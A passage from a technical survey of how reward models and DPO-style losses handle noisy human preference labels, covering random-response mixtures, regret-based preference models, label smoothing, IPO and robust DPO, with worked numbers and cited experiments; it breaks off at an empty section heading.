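The package *rl-teacher* is an early public implementation of the 2017 method. OpenAI's *gathering human feedback* lists its parts as a reward predictor, an example agent and a web app for collecting labels. According to the code's notes, these parts and the connections to simulated environments implement the full system in the paper. The notes describe the web app, the simulated labels and the schedule for requesting labels, but they do not mention the 10% assumption, so users cannot tell from them whether the loss includes it.

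Rahtz is more open about omitting the term. He lists it with other features he left out, including the ensemble and the penalty on large weights, and says he reached his main goals without them. His agents learned to move a dot to the middle of a screen and to play Pong from simulated labels, and to keep level with other cars in Enduro from his own labels. So the term isn't necessary for learning these tasks, but he doesn't report a run with it, so its effect on performance is unknown.

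The standard loss for language models, as Lambert presents it, has no random-response term. The reward trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's library for training language models, logs the average Bradley–Terry loss, according to the guide *reward trainer*.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* lists accuracy and margin, the average reward gap, among the other quantities that the trainer records. Adding a random-response term would probably change the margin more than the accuracy. But a larger margin would not prove that the term had helped, because assuming too high a rate also widens the gaps.

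The table summarises where each system allows for constant errors.

| System | In the reward model's loss | In the simulated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Yes, 10% random answers | No |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Yes, 10% random answers | In separate tests with added errors |
| *rl-teacher* | Not mentioned in its notes | Not mentioned in its notes |
| Rahtz, *learning from human preferences* | No | Not mentioned in its notes |
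| imitation | Optional, off by default | No, softmax noise only |
| *B-Pref*, including PEBBLE | No | Optional, 10% flips in one test |
| Language model loss in Lambert | No | Not applicable |
| TRL, according to *reward trainer* | None described | Not applicable |

Only Rahtz and B-Pref explain why they left the term out of the loss, and neither claims that labellers make no errors on easy pairs.

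Software for combining crowd workers' judgments can model errors in more detail. Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.pairwise.noisy_bt.NoisyBradleyTerry* extends the Bradley–Terry model with two parameters for each worker, their reliability and their tendency to choose the item on the left. It estimates both from the data, so a careless worker and a careful one can have different error rates. It scores the items that workers have compared, but it does not train a network that could score new ones.

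## 2022 to 2026: tests of the softmax on human and model preferences

The softmax likelihood can fail because labellers judge a clip by something other than its summed reward, or because their error rate does not fall to zero as the reward gap grows. These failures are easy to confuse, because a careful labeller with a different standard will also prefer some clips whose predicted reward is much lower.

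### Summed reward or regret

Suppose a delivery agent loses one point per step until it reaches its destination. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the destination, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the softmax predicts an even split among labellers, but most people would probably pick the first clip.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret instead, which is how far a clip falls short of optimal behaviour. Let V*(s) be the most total reward that an agent can expect to collect from state s onwards. When the outcome of every action is certain, the regret of a clip is

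V*(start) − [return + V*(end)].

Optimal clips have a regret of 0 and all others have a positive regret. In the example, the agent loses two points by taking two steps away and ends up two steps further from its destination, so that clip has a regret of 4. The regret model puts the difference in regret into the same logistic function and predicts that σ(4) = 98% of labellers will choose the first clip.

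When outcomes depend on chance, the regret model scores each action by its expected result. Buying a lottery ticket therefore counts as a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins and the return is high.

Knox and colleagues tested which standard people use by collecting preferences through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The labellers compared clips of a delivery agent moving around a grid. The agent gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for running into a sheep. It loses one point for each step on white road and two for each step on brick. Some cells hold a coin, which adds one point, or a roadblock, which subtracts one. Regret predicted the labellers' preferences better than return did. They also learned a reward function from the preferences under each assumption, and the policies from the regret version tended to perform better.

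Modelling preferences by summed reward has a weakness in tasks that end on success. If each step earned a point instead of costing one, the agent would do best by never finishing. But people who judge by summed reward would give the same labels in both cases, because the two rewards differ only by a constant per step. Regret differs between them because different actions are optimal. In grid worlds of this kind, learning from summed reward failed catastrophically with both human and synthetic preferences unless the researchers added a workaround.

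A model based on return can misclassify labels based on regret as careless mistakes. Suppose one clip follows the best route along three cells of brick road, for a return of −6, and another shows the agent driving three cells the wrong way on white road, for a return of −3. With the true rewards, the softmax predicts that 95% of labellers will prefer the wrong way. The regret model predicts that 99.8% will prefer the brick road, because going the wrong way loses three points and coming back loses another three. Even if these labellers made no mistakes, a mixture likelihood that adds 10% random answers to the softmax would treat each label for the brick road as slightly more likely to be random than attentive.

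Training has no access to the true rewards, so it adjusts the reward model's outputs until they fit the labels. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by return. The reward model then learns the optimal advantage, which is the negative of each step's regret, and the developer uses it as a reward. In the example, the model would give 0 to each step along the brick road and −2 to each step the wrong way. These values rank the clips as the labellers did, but they are not the task's rewards.

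People's standards also depend on how researchers ask. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to move labellers towards a chosen preference model. Showing them each clip's return or regret worked for both models, as did training them to apply one of the models. In a follow-up, however, people who had to apply their training to a new task did not conform to one of the models, possibly because the procedure tired them. Rewording the question helped only for some models in some settings. The 2022 result may therefore not hold for the contractors in the original 2017 study, who had explicit instructions on what to prefer.

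None of this tests whether errors disappear as the difference between the options grows. The regret model changes the input to the logistic function but keeps the function, so its error probability also approaches zero. The distinction between return and regret also matters little for most language models because, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, developers usually train them on single-step decisions. For these models, the first question is whether any set of scores fits the preferences.

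### What training recovers when no reward fits

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data instead of assuming a true reward exists. For each prompt and pair of answers, the data give a probability that one answer beats the other. A Bradley–Terry reward may not reproduce all of these probabilities.

One way to guarantee that it does is to draw the preferred and rejected answers independently for each prompt, say from a good model and a bad one. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability of appearing as a preferred answer to its probability of appearing as a rejected one. The guarantee fails if a developer produces each preferred answer by editing the rejected one, because the two are then not independent.

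Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no reward fits the preferences, training still finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest on average to the real ones. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra cross-entropy loss from using the wrong probabilities. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so the recovered reward depends on which pairs the labellers saw.

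This explains the earlier BeamRider example, in which adding easy comparisons lowered the value of a ship although the contractors' values had not changed. When 10% of answers are random, no Bradley–Terry reward fits those clips. The labels favour the better of two neighbouring clips by odds of 9.8 to 1. Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply from one pair of neighbours to the next, so the odds favouring the best clip over the worst should be 96 to 1, but they are actually 18 to 1.

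A shortfall like this could reveal a constant error rate if labellers compare at least three options with one another. But it can also have other causes, such as a mix of careful and careless labellers.

More data does not remove the misfit. In a synthetic experiment with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on two sets of preferences, one that fitted Bradley–Terry and one that they had altered to break the fit without changing the best-fitting reward. The learned rewards moved towards that reward in both cases.

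| Number of comparisons | Average error in predicted probabilities, Bradley–Terry fits | Average error, Bradley–Terry does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 6.9 percentage points | 10.2 |
| 8,192 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 131,072 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

Random answers would be a harder case than this one, because they also move the best-fitting reward, as in BeamRider.

### When the right order is enough

A developer who only uses the reward model to choose the best of several candidate answers may not need these probabilities, because any rewards that rank the answers correctly will do. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that the correct order, which they call order consistency, is what reward modelling needs, and that Bradley–Terry is one of several ways to get it.

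Their alternative splits each labelled pair into two examples, a winner and a loser. An ordinary classifier learns to predict whether a single answer is a winner, and its output before conversion to a probability serves as the reward. The classifier does not have to model the difference between two answers, so developers can use methods other than neural networks, such as decision trees.

The theory allows labellers to be right with any probability that rises with the true reward gap, so it covers the mixture likelihood. But it guarantees correct ranking only if the reward model agrees with nearly all the labels. If labellers flip their answers 5% of the time on every pair, no model can agree with more than 95% of new labels on average. At that limit, the theorem guarantees the right order on at most about 11% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The ranking may still be good in practice.

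Sun and colleagues carried out more than 12,000 runs, combining six language models, two prompt datasets (one on helpfulness, one on harmlessness), three ways of sampling answers, six noise levels, four amounts of data, three reward-model implementations and five random seeds. Existing reward models replaced human labellers and also judged the results. For each test prompt, the newly trained reward model picked the best of 500 answers, and the researchers measured how much the judge's score improved over the base model.

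The simulated labeller chose the better answer with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the true reward gap. Six values of β between 0.5 and 10 were used to vary the noise, giving training sets of 40,000 labels with 5% to 38% of them wrong. Bradley–Terry did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but it lost more performance as the error rate rose. With β fixed at 1, the classifiers did better than Bradley–Terry at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels.

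The labels came from the softmax, so these results are not evidence against it as a description of labels. A Bradley–Terry reward equal to β times the true reward would have matched the label probabilities exactly, but the classifiers often chose better answers. So when one loss outperforms another, a developer can't infer that the better-performing loss makes the correct assumption about errors.

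Another experiment shows why constant errors may be hard to notice in this kind of data. Sun and colleagues ranked ten answers to a prompt, paired the middle two, and found that the reward gap was about as small as in randomly chosen pairs. Constant errors are hard to see in pairs that close. The researchers trained better reward models by comparing answers to different prompts, especially when answers to the same prompt were too alike. Such comparisons could include more large gaps, where constant errors do the most damage, but the softmax noise in these tests rarely caused errors on those pairs.

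### Why disagreement on easy pairs gives only an upper limit

Whether labelling errors disappear can determine which behaviour a learned reward favours. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one with an equal chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risky action is better if a win pays 11 and worse if it pays 9. In both cases, a labeller who compares returns without error will prefer a win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to a loss, so the labels cannot show which action is better.

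Softmax error rates can, in principle, distinguish a win of 11 from a win of 9. One label in 60,000 would favour the safe outcome over a win of 11, and one in 8,100 would favour it over a win of 9. If 10% of answers are random, both rates are about 5.0%, and a developer would need some other comparison to tell the two wins apart.

An obvious way to look for constant errors is to take the pairs that labellers marked as "much better" and count how often a reward model disagrees with the labels. Suppose it disagrees with 6% of labels that it did not train on. If labellers flip a share ε of these labels and the reward model independently ranks a share m of the pairs wrongly, the rate of disagreement is

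ε + m(1 − 2ε).

The reward model and the labels would disagree on 6% of pairs if the reward model were perfect and 6% of labels were flipped, if 3% of labels were flipped and the reward model were wrong on 3.2% of pairs, or if the labels were perfect and the reward model were wrong on 6% of pairs. The flip rate is therefore at most 6%, and the random-response rate at most 12%, but both could be zero. These limits hold only if the reward model has not learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes.

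Reward models can make such errors. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, then tested them on pairs from one of the four that another reward model had relabelled. The average reward gap was between 8.8 and 11.3. If the gaps were normally distributed with those averages, the softmax would predict that 4% to 5% of pairs were in the wrong order. The actual figure was between 18% and 26%. Because a reward model produced the test labels, this excess cannot come from human slips in labelling them.

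Comparing labellers with one another avoids errors by the reward model, but random error is not the only possible explanation for their disagreements. If two people each flip 5% of their answers at random on easy pairs, they will disagree on 9.5% of those pairs. They would disagree equally often if 5% of people sincerely preferred the other answer, or if 19% of the supposedly easy pairs were so ambiguous that people split evenly on them.

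Differences in taste can be far larger than 5%. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) fitted several rankings at once to human answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice when it cannot save everyone. One ranking, which accounted for 59% of the answers, favoured children and pregnant women. Another, which accounted for 26%, favoured law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, over children and pregnant women. A model with one ranking has to treat many of the second group's answers as errors, and those errors do not become rarer when the first group feels more strongly.

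The strength rating can be misleading because a labeller who presses keys at random also rates strength at random. Suppose 10% of answers are random and a quarter of those are rated "much better", while attentive labellers use that rating 10% of the time. Random answers then make up 22% of all "much better" labels. If 5% of random answers are rated "much better" instead, the share falls to 5%. Selecting easy pairs by someone else's rating would avoid this problem, because one person's slip would not affect which of that person's answers are counted.

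### Coin flips in language models' choices

Language models can answer the same question many times, which makes it easier to separate random answers from close judgments. Chawla and colleagues asked seven open-weight models to choose between two options in four tasks: which joke is funnier, whom a car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, which gives 1,225 pairs. The models judged every pair in both orders and with four versions of the instructions, several times each.

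The researchers fitted the mixture likelihood, estimating a score for each item and a random-response rate from the choices. They included the coin-flip term because language models often refuse to choose, especially in ethical dilemmas, and may say they are picking at random.

Before fitting the mixture, they tested whether any single ranking could explain the choices. If a model's choices come from a single scale with independent noise, and it picks A over B and B over C at least half of the time each, it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The same holds for the mixture likelihood, because the probability of picking the higher-scored option still rises with the gap in scores when coin flips are added at a constant rate.

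In nearly every combination of model and task, the choices broke this rule by more than chance would explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. A constant rate of random answers cannot produce such a cycle.

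The test uses each item's average win rate because the items' scores are unknown. Chawla and colleagues justify this with an approximation that works when the scores are close together. In tasks where the scores are very far apart, some of the measured violations could come from the approximation.

They then allowed each language model up to five rankings, each with its own random-response rate, and assumed that the model picks one of them for each answer. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking in every task except jokes, while Qwen 2.5 14B needed the equivalent of about four and a half for half-lives. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest US city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. This is a persistent confusion about one city, since random responses would have spread the errors over all of them.

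To compare predictions, the researchers hid all the answers on a fifth of the pairs at a time and fitted three models to the rest: plain Bradley–Terry, Bradley–Terry with coin flips, and several rankings with coin flips. The third matched or beat the other two in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. The researchers plot the effect of adding only the coin-flip term but discuss only the gains from several rankings, and they do not report the random-response rates estimated for the seven models. For Qwen 3.6 35B on the Moral Machine, one ranking with coin flips predicted the choice probabilities less accurately than several rankings did.

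A random-response rate estimated from a single ranking would be hard to interpret. Suppose a model follows one ranking 90% of the time and the exact reverse the other 10%. The probability of a choice is then 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.1σ(−Δ), which is also the formula for a flip rate of 10%. Fitting a single ranking would therefore give a random-response rate of 20%, even though none of the answers were random.

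In simulations, Chawla and colleagues recovered the scores and the random-response rate almost perfectly when there was one ranking. With five rankings, the fit consistently underestimated the rate. Both results relied on repeated comparisons among a small set of items, which reward-model data usually lack.

### When the softmax decides which labels are wrong

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on data in which 33.6% of the labels wrongly favoured the answer with the lower true reward. These wrong labels were mostly on close pairs, so the test was less harsh than it looks when compared with one random answer in ten.

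The researchers measured how much a developer gains from more preference data. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the true rewards and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts. They then used each small model to choose among up to 8,192 answers per test prompt and recorded its highest average true reward across the different numbers of candidates. The improvement grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and √(log M) rises by only 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000.

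For the noisy version, Aouad and colleagues drew each label from the softmax applied to the true reward gap. The same growth law still fit the results well, though slightly less closely. With the smallest reward model, it explained 95% of the variation between dataset sizes, compared with 99% for error-free labels.

A softmax error rate of 33.6% corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.68, so most of the pairs must have been close. On easy pairs, this procedure hardly ever produces a wrong label. The small models were also trained with the plain logistic loss, which exactly matches how the label errors were generated. The experiment therefore shows that reward models can tolerate many errors on close pairs, but it does not test errors on easy ones.

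The mathematical argument behind the growth law would probably still hold with a constant random-error rate. For noisy labels, it ranks each answer by the share of its comparisons it wins, and random labels shrink the expected differences between these shares without changing their order. But the argument assumes labels on every pair within a fixed set of answers, and it does not use a reward model trained with the logistic loss.

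The researchers could test a constant error rate by replacing a tenth of the noisy labels with coin flips. This would raise the share of wrong labels only from 33.6% to 35.2%, but about 5% of the labels on the easiest pairs would then be wrong.

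## 2023 to 2026: label smoothing, unbiased losses and the mixture compared

Much recent work on wrong preference labels concerns DPO, which trains a language model directly on preference pairs. Researchers have changed its loss to address two opposite problems. When all the labels on similar pairs agree, the logistic loss widens the reward gap without limit. When some of the labels are wrong, the gap is too small. A change that helps with one problem can make the other worse.

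### Unanimous labels and infinite gaps

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that an infinite gap Δ makes the penalty for drifting from the reference model ineffective. The best policy multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(Δ/β), so the losing answer gets a probability of zero whatever the penalty strength β.

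This can happen even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer an answer and a developer collects three labels, all three will favour it 51% of the time. A pair with a single label is always unanimous. Azar and colleagues expect this kind of overfitting to be a particular problem for language models, because there are so many possible prompts and answers.

They suggest that separate reward models are less affected because developers regularise them, which keeps the gaps finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. In a small experiment with three possible answers and one label for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking, DPO put all the probability on the top answer at every penalty strength. A random-response term would not have prevented this, because the mixture's gaps also keep growing when labels are unanimous.

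### A squared loss with a finite target

The remedy that Azar and colleagues propose is identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. With Δ defined as for DPO, the loss for one label is

(Δ − ½)² / β.

If the labels are unanimous, training moves the gap between two answers towards ½ rather than towards infinity. With β = 0.1, a gap of ½ multiplies the reference model's odds by e⁵, or about 148. With β = 1, it multiplies them by only 1.65, so β controls how far the policy moves. In the experiment with three answers, IPO kept the policy close to the reference model when the penalty was strong. The paper tests IPO only on small problems like this one and leaves language models to future work.

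With enough data, and with pairs drawn independently, an IPO gap equals the difference between the two answers' win rates against typical answers, not a difference in log-odds. If one answer wins 90% of such comparisons and another wins 60%, the gap is 0.30.

Because of this, flipping labels at a constant rate ε shrinks every gap in IPO by the same proportion, whereas the logistic loss compresses gaps unevenly. A win rate of w becomes (1 − 2ε)w + ε, so with 5% flips the two win rates become 86% and 59%, and the gap falls by 10% to 0.27. This has the same effect as a slightly larger β. The drawback is that IPO hardly distinguishes between very good answers, because win rates of 98% and 99.9% differ by only 0.019.

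### Label smoothing as a bound on the mixture

Eric Mitchell, one of the researchers who introduced DPO, proposed a different change in a 2023 note. His conservative DPO is label smoothing applied to the DPO loss:

L_smooth = −(1 − ε)·log σ(Δ) − ε·log σ(−Δ).

Because training with smoothing settles at a finite gap even when labels are unanimous, this loss also prevents infinite gaps.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, show how label smoothing is related to the mixture. In terms of the flip rate, the mixture likelihood is

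(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ),

with ε = λ/2. The logarithm is a concave function, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, and it gives

log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)] ≥ (1 − ε)·log σ(Δ) + ε·log σ(−Δ).

The left side is the negative of the mixture loss, and the right side is the negative of the smoothed loss. The smoothed loss is therefore at least as large as the mixture loss, so conservative DPO minimises an upper bound on the mixture loss.

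This approximation is worst on pairs with large gaps, where random errors have the greatest effect on the fit. At Δ = 0, both losses are 0.69. At a gap of 10, the mixture loss is 3.0 and the smoothed loss is 9.5 if the label contradicts the model. If the label agrees, the mixture loss is 0.05 and the smoothed loss is 0.50.

### The unbiased loss

Chowdhury and colleagues propose another loss, which they call robust DPO:

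L_unbiased = [−(1 − ε)·log σ(Δ) + ε·log σ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε).

The unbiased loss, averaged over random flips, equals the plain loss on the unflipped label. For a pair that the model ranks correctly with a gap of 10, and with ε = 0.05, the loss is −0.56 if the label is correct and 10.56 if it is flipped. Weighted by 0.95 and 0.05, the unrounded losses average 0.00005, the plain loss for the correct label.

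Smoothing and the unbiased loss are closely related. The plain losses for the two possible labels on a pair always differ by the reward gap. Writing L for the plain loss, we can therefore simplify both formulas:

L_smooth = L + εΔ

L_unbiased = L − εΔ / (1 − 2ε).

Smoothing adds a penalty on large gaps, and the unbiased loss adds a bonus for them. Each adjustment is linear in the gap, and its slope is the same for every label, however plausible the label looks. Both losses remain convex in the gap, because adding a linear function to a convex function leaves it convex.

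Because of the bonus, the unbiased loss has no lower limit. If every label agrees with the model, the loss keeps falling by about 0.056 for each extra unit of gap. The gradient of the plain loss shrinks as the gap grows, but the gradient of the unbiased loss stays above 0.055. The problem that Azar and colleagues described is therefore worse with the unbiased loss.

The correction also makes the loss noisier. The normalised loss above has a standard deviation over random flips of √(ε(1 − ε))·|Δ| / (1 − 2ε), which is 0.24 times the gap at a flip rate of 5%. At a gap of 10, the average loss is almost zero, but the standard deviation is 2.4.

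Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for a simple type of policy, assuming that unflipped labels follow the softmax and that the flip rate ε is known. According to the bound, flips multiply the number of labels required by roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)², which is 1.23 at a flip rate of 5% and 25 at 40%. In practice, they choose the rate by trying several values.

### Is the mixture loss biased?

Chowdhury and colleagues criticize the mixture and smoothed losses as biased, meaning that the average loss over random flips differs from the plain loss on clean labels. That is correct, but it does not imply that both losses lead to the wrong reward gap.

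Consider a pair with a true gap of 3, which attentive labellers would judge correctly 95.3% of the time. With 5% flips, 90.7% of the observed labels favour the better answer. The average mixture loss is a cross-entropy between that percentage and the model's prediction for it, and so it is lowest when they are equal:

(1 − 2ε)σ(Δ) + ε = 0.907.

The left side rises steadily with Δ when ε is below one half, so Δ = 3 is the only solution. The average mixture loss there is 0.31, whereas the average plain loss on clean labels would be 0.19. Both losses have their minimum at the true gap.

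The objection is justified for the smoothed loss. Flips have already moved the observed share from 95.3% to 90.7%, and smoothing moves the model's target further in the same direction, to 86.7%, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.87. If the developer wants to recover the true gap, smoothing corrects in the wrong direction.

The advantages of the mixture and the unbiased loss both depend on knowing the flip rate. The argument also assumes that the reward model can represent the true gaps and that training finds the minimum. Training may not find it, because the mixture loss is not convex.

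### The losses at a 5% flip rate

The table shows the gap each loss would recover from unlimited labels on a single pair. The mixture and the unbiased loss use the correct flip rate, and the smoothed loss uses the same ε.

| True gap | Plain | Smoothed | Mixture | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.87 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 2.90 | 2.23 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 2.94 | 2.25 | 10 | 10 |

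Smoothing also makes the compression more uneven. It shrinks a gap of 1 by 21% and a gap of 10 by 77%. In the earlier BeamRider example with three clips, smoothing lowers the fitted value of a ship from 1.95 to 1.50.

The mixture and unbiased losses look equivalent in this table, but they treat individual labels very differently. The next table gives their gradient weights.

| Loss | Label contradicts the model (Δ = −10) | Equal scores (Δ = 0) | Label agrees (Δ = 10) |
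|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00005 |
| Smoothed | 0.95 | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Mixture | 0.0008 | 0.45 | 0.00004 |
| Unbiased | 1.06 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

The mixture gives almost no weight to a label that contradicts a confident prediction. The unbiased loss gives that label slightly more weight than the plain loss does, and depends on the many correct labels to cancel its effect. At a gap of 10, each correct label pushes the gap up by 0.056 and each flipped label pushes it down by 1.056, so 95 correct labels balance 5 flipped ones.

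The balance holds only on average. In a batch of 100 labels on easy pairs, a 5% flip rate produces eight or more flips about one time in eight. With exactly eight flips, the unbiased loss has a net weight of 3.3 in the wrong direction. That is more than the combined weight that six labels on close pairs have under the plain loss when the model scores those pairs as equal. With the mixture, the net weight is only 0.003. Chance errors on easy pairs disturb the rest of the reward model far more under the unbiased loss than under the mixture.

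If the labels concern only one pair, or a group of pairs with the same gap, both losses give the same estimate even from a limited sample. Writing s for the share of labels that favour the better answer, the solution is

σ(Δ) = (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

With a 5% error rate, the unbiased loss and the mixture loss both give an estimated reward gap of 2.83 when 90% of a pair's labels favour one response. If more than 95% do, neither loss has a minimum at a finite gap. The two losses start to differ when the same network has to fit many pairs with different gaps.

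### Which loss suits which purpose

The plain loss is reasonable when most errors are on close pairs. Smoothing suits a developer who worries about overconfidence and does not need the size of the reward gaps. It keeps unanimous labels from producing infinite gaps, and it preserves the ranking when there is enough data on each pair. IPO does the same, but it limits the gaps more tightly and does not require the developer to choose a flip rate.

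The mixture is better for a developer who wants accurate reward gaps and expects a few careless answers on obvious pairs. It needs a limit on the size of the rewards, and it may be slow to correct a model that is confidently wrong. The unbiased loss corrects such a model quickly and remains convex, but it needs plenty of data and a stronger limit on the gaps.

Smoothing can also be justified without mislabelling. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, treat a single label as a noisy estimate of how many people prefer an answer. Smoothing makes the gradient estimate less variable but introduces bias. If a share q of people prefer the answer, the smoothing rate that minimises the expected squared error is 2q(1 − q). This rate is 0.5 for an even split, where the label is ignored, but 0.095 when 95% of people agree and 0.002 when 99.9% do. By this argument, close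 pairs need much more smoothing than easy ones, so a single rate for all pairs is a poor compromise.

Nobody knows q in advance, so Huang and colleagues group pairs by the model's confidence and set each group's smoothing rate to the proportion of its labels that contradict the model's predictions. If the model ranks its most confident group correctly, the rate there approaches the constant flip rate. But the method smooths by that rate instead of correcting for it. If 95% of labels favour an answer, training converges to a prediction of 90.5%, the same as with a fixed rate of 5%. The method was competitive with DPO on language models with 7 and 15 billion parameters.

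### What DPO software offers

Developers can try most of these losses without implementing them. In the 2025 releases of Hugging Face's TRL library, the DPO trainer used the plain logistic loss by default, and its `loss_type` setting offered IPO and the robust loss of Chowdhury and colleagues. A separate setting, `label_smoothing`, set ε and defaulted to 0. Raising it above 0 turned the default loss into conservative DPO.

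A user who selected the robust loss but left label_smoothing at 0 would get the plain loss, because the robust loss reduces to it when ε is 0. The list of losses did not include the mixture.

### Tests of the unbiased loss

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO on a task where they could measure the true reward. The language model, GPT-2 Large, had to complete IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. They generated four completions for each opening and scored them with a sentiment classifier. For training, they kept the 10,000 pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, then reversed 40% of the labels at random.

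The table gives the average sentiment score after 1,000 training steps, where 1 is the most positive. The last column is for models trained by reinforcement learning on a separate reward model, which had been trained for 1,000 steps with the same kind of loss.

| Loss | Trained directly on pairs | Separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no flips | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Plain, 40% flips | 0.88 | 0.78 |
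| Smoothed, 40% flips | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| IPO, 40% flips | 0.82 | Not tested |
| Unbiased, 40% flips | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The unbiased loss clearly did best. For DPO, smoothing was worse than making no correction, as the population gaps would suggest. When 40% of the labels on an obvious pair are flipped, the plain loss fits a gap of 0.41, and smoothing at the same rate reduces it to 0.08. With a separate reward model, however, smoothing improved the score from 0.78 to 0.87. A reward model with small gaps can still rank answers correctly, and the reinforcement learning step may be able to use small differences.

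These results do not carry over easily to a random-response rate of 10%. A flip rate of 40% corresponds to a random-response rate of 80%. The researchers also removed the closest pairs, and before the flips every label favoured the higher-scoring completion. Such a test hardly penalises a loss that keeps widening the gap, because there is no finite gap at which it should stop. The paper derives the smoothed loss from the mixture, but its experiments do not include the mixture itself.

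In a second experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues used Anthropic's dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless answers, where the true error rate is unknown, and added no flips. They tried four flip rates between 0.1 and 0.4 for robust DPO, which uses the unbiased loss. The best was 0.1, so they used it for smoothing too. Another language model then compared each trained model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. For GPT-2 Large, the win rate improved on the starting model's by 24.3% with the unbiased loss, 22.2% with the plain loss and 18.3% with smoothing. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the improvements were 51.2%, 45.8% and 39.2%.

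The results at ε = 0.1 do not show that 10% of Anthropic's labels are flipped, because robust DPO may have helped by making larger updates. At that setting, its unbiased loss adds 0.125 to the weight of every label, including correct ones, whereas smoothing subtracts 0.1. Chowdhury and colleagues describe robust DPO's updates as more aggressive. If the plain loss had moved the model too little, larger updates would have helped even with perfect labels. Comparing robust and plain DPO at several values of β and lengths of training would help to separate this effect from that of label noise.

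### Smoothing and flipping labels for reward models

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, looked for the labels most likely to be wrong instead of applying one correction to every label. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's data, each with the examples in a different order, and averaged the ten reward gaps for each pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, which means that the models tended to score the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label.

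To check this measure, the researchers had GPT-4 relabel a validation set. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the highest average gap, 54.4% where the gap was near zero, and 16.4% among the 500 pairs with the lowest. GPT-4 can also mislabel pairs, but the pattern suggests that many labels with strongly negative gaps are wrong.

The 95.6% does not give the error rate on easy pairs, because a careless label on an obvious pair produces a large negative gap and so puts the pair in the lowest group instead of the highest. An estimate of that rate would need to include easy pairs from both groups.

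Wang and colleagues then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. The models trained on the two tenths with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on the validation set. Reversing the labels in those two tenths made them useful for training. These flips were meant to correct errors, unlike the artificial errors in the IMDb experiment.

Label smoothing helped in a different part of the data, the tenth with the largest gaps. When a reward model trained only on this tenth, its training loss fell quickly to zero while its validation loss rose. Soft labels prevented this and improved accuracy. These labels were mostly right, so smoothing helped here by preventing overfitting rather than correcting for errors.

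The researchers also used these reward models to train language models, and asked GPT-4 to compare those language models with one trained in the standard way. Some versions added a margin based on the average gap to the loss, so that the reward model would score clearly different answers further apart.

| Change to the reward model's training | Harmlessness: wins / ties / losses | Helpfulness: wins / ties / losses |
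|---|---|---|
| Reverse the lowest 10% of labels | 66% / 24% / 10% | 20% / 60% / 20% |
| Margin only | 22% / 72% / 6% | 21% / 58% / 21% |
| Reverse the lowest 10%, with margin | 59% / 35% / 6% | 28% / 56% / 16% |
| Soft labels, with margin | 69% / 24% / 7% | 24% / 60% / 16% |

Reversing labels made a large difference to harmlessness and none to helpfulness. A constant rate of careless errors should affect both kinds of label, so the reversed labels probably included many systematic disagreements about what counts as harmless. Label smoothing was combined with the margin, so its separate effect is unclear, though the margin alone won far fewer comparisons on harmlessness.

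Wang and colleagues report that they tried traditional methods for noisy labels and found them poorly suited to preferences, because such methods usually assume the same error rate for every example. That criticism also applies to the mixture with a fixed λ, but they do not say whether they tested that mixture.

### A comparison at several flip rates

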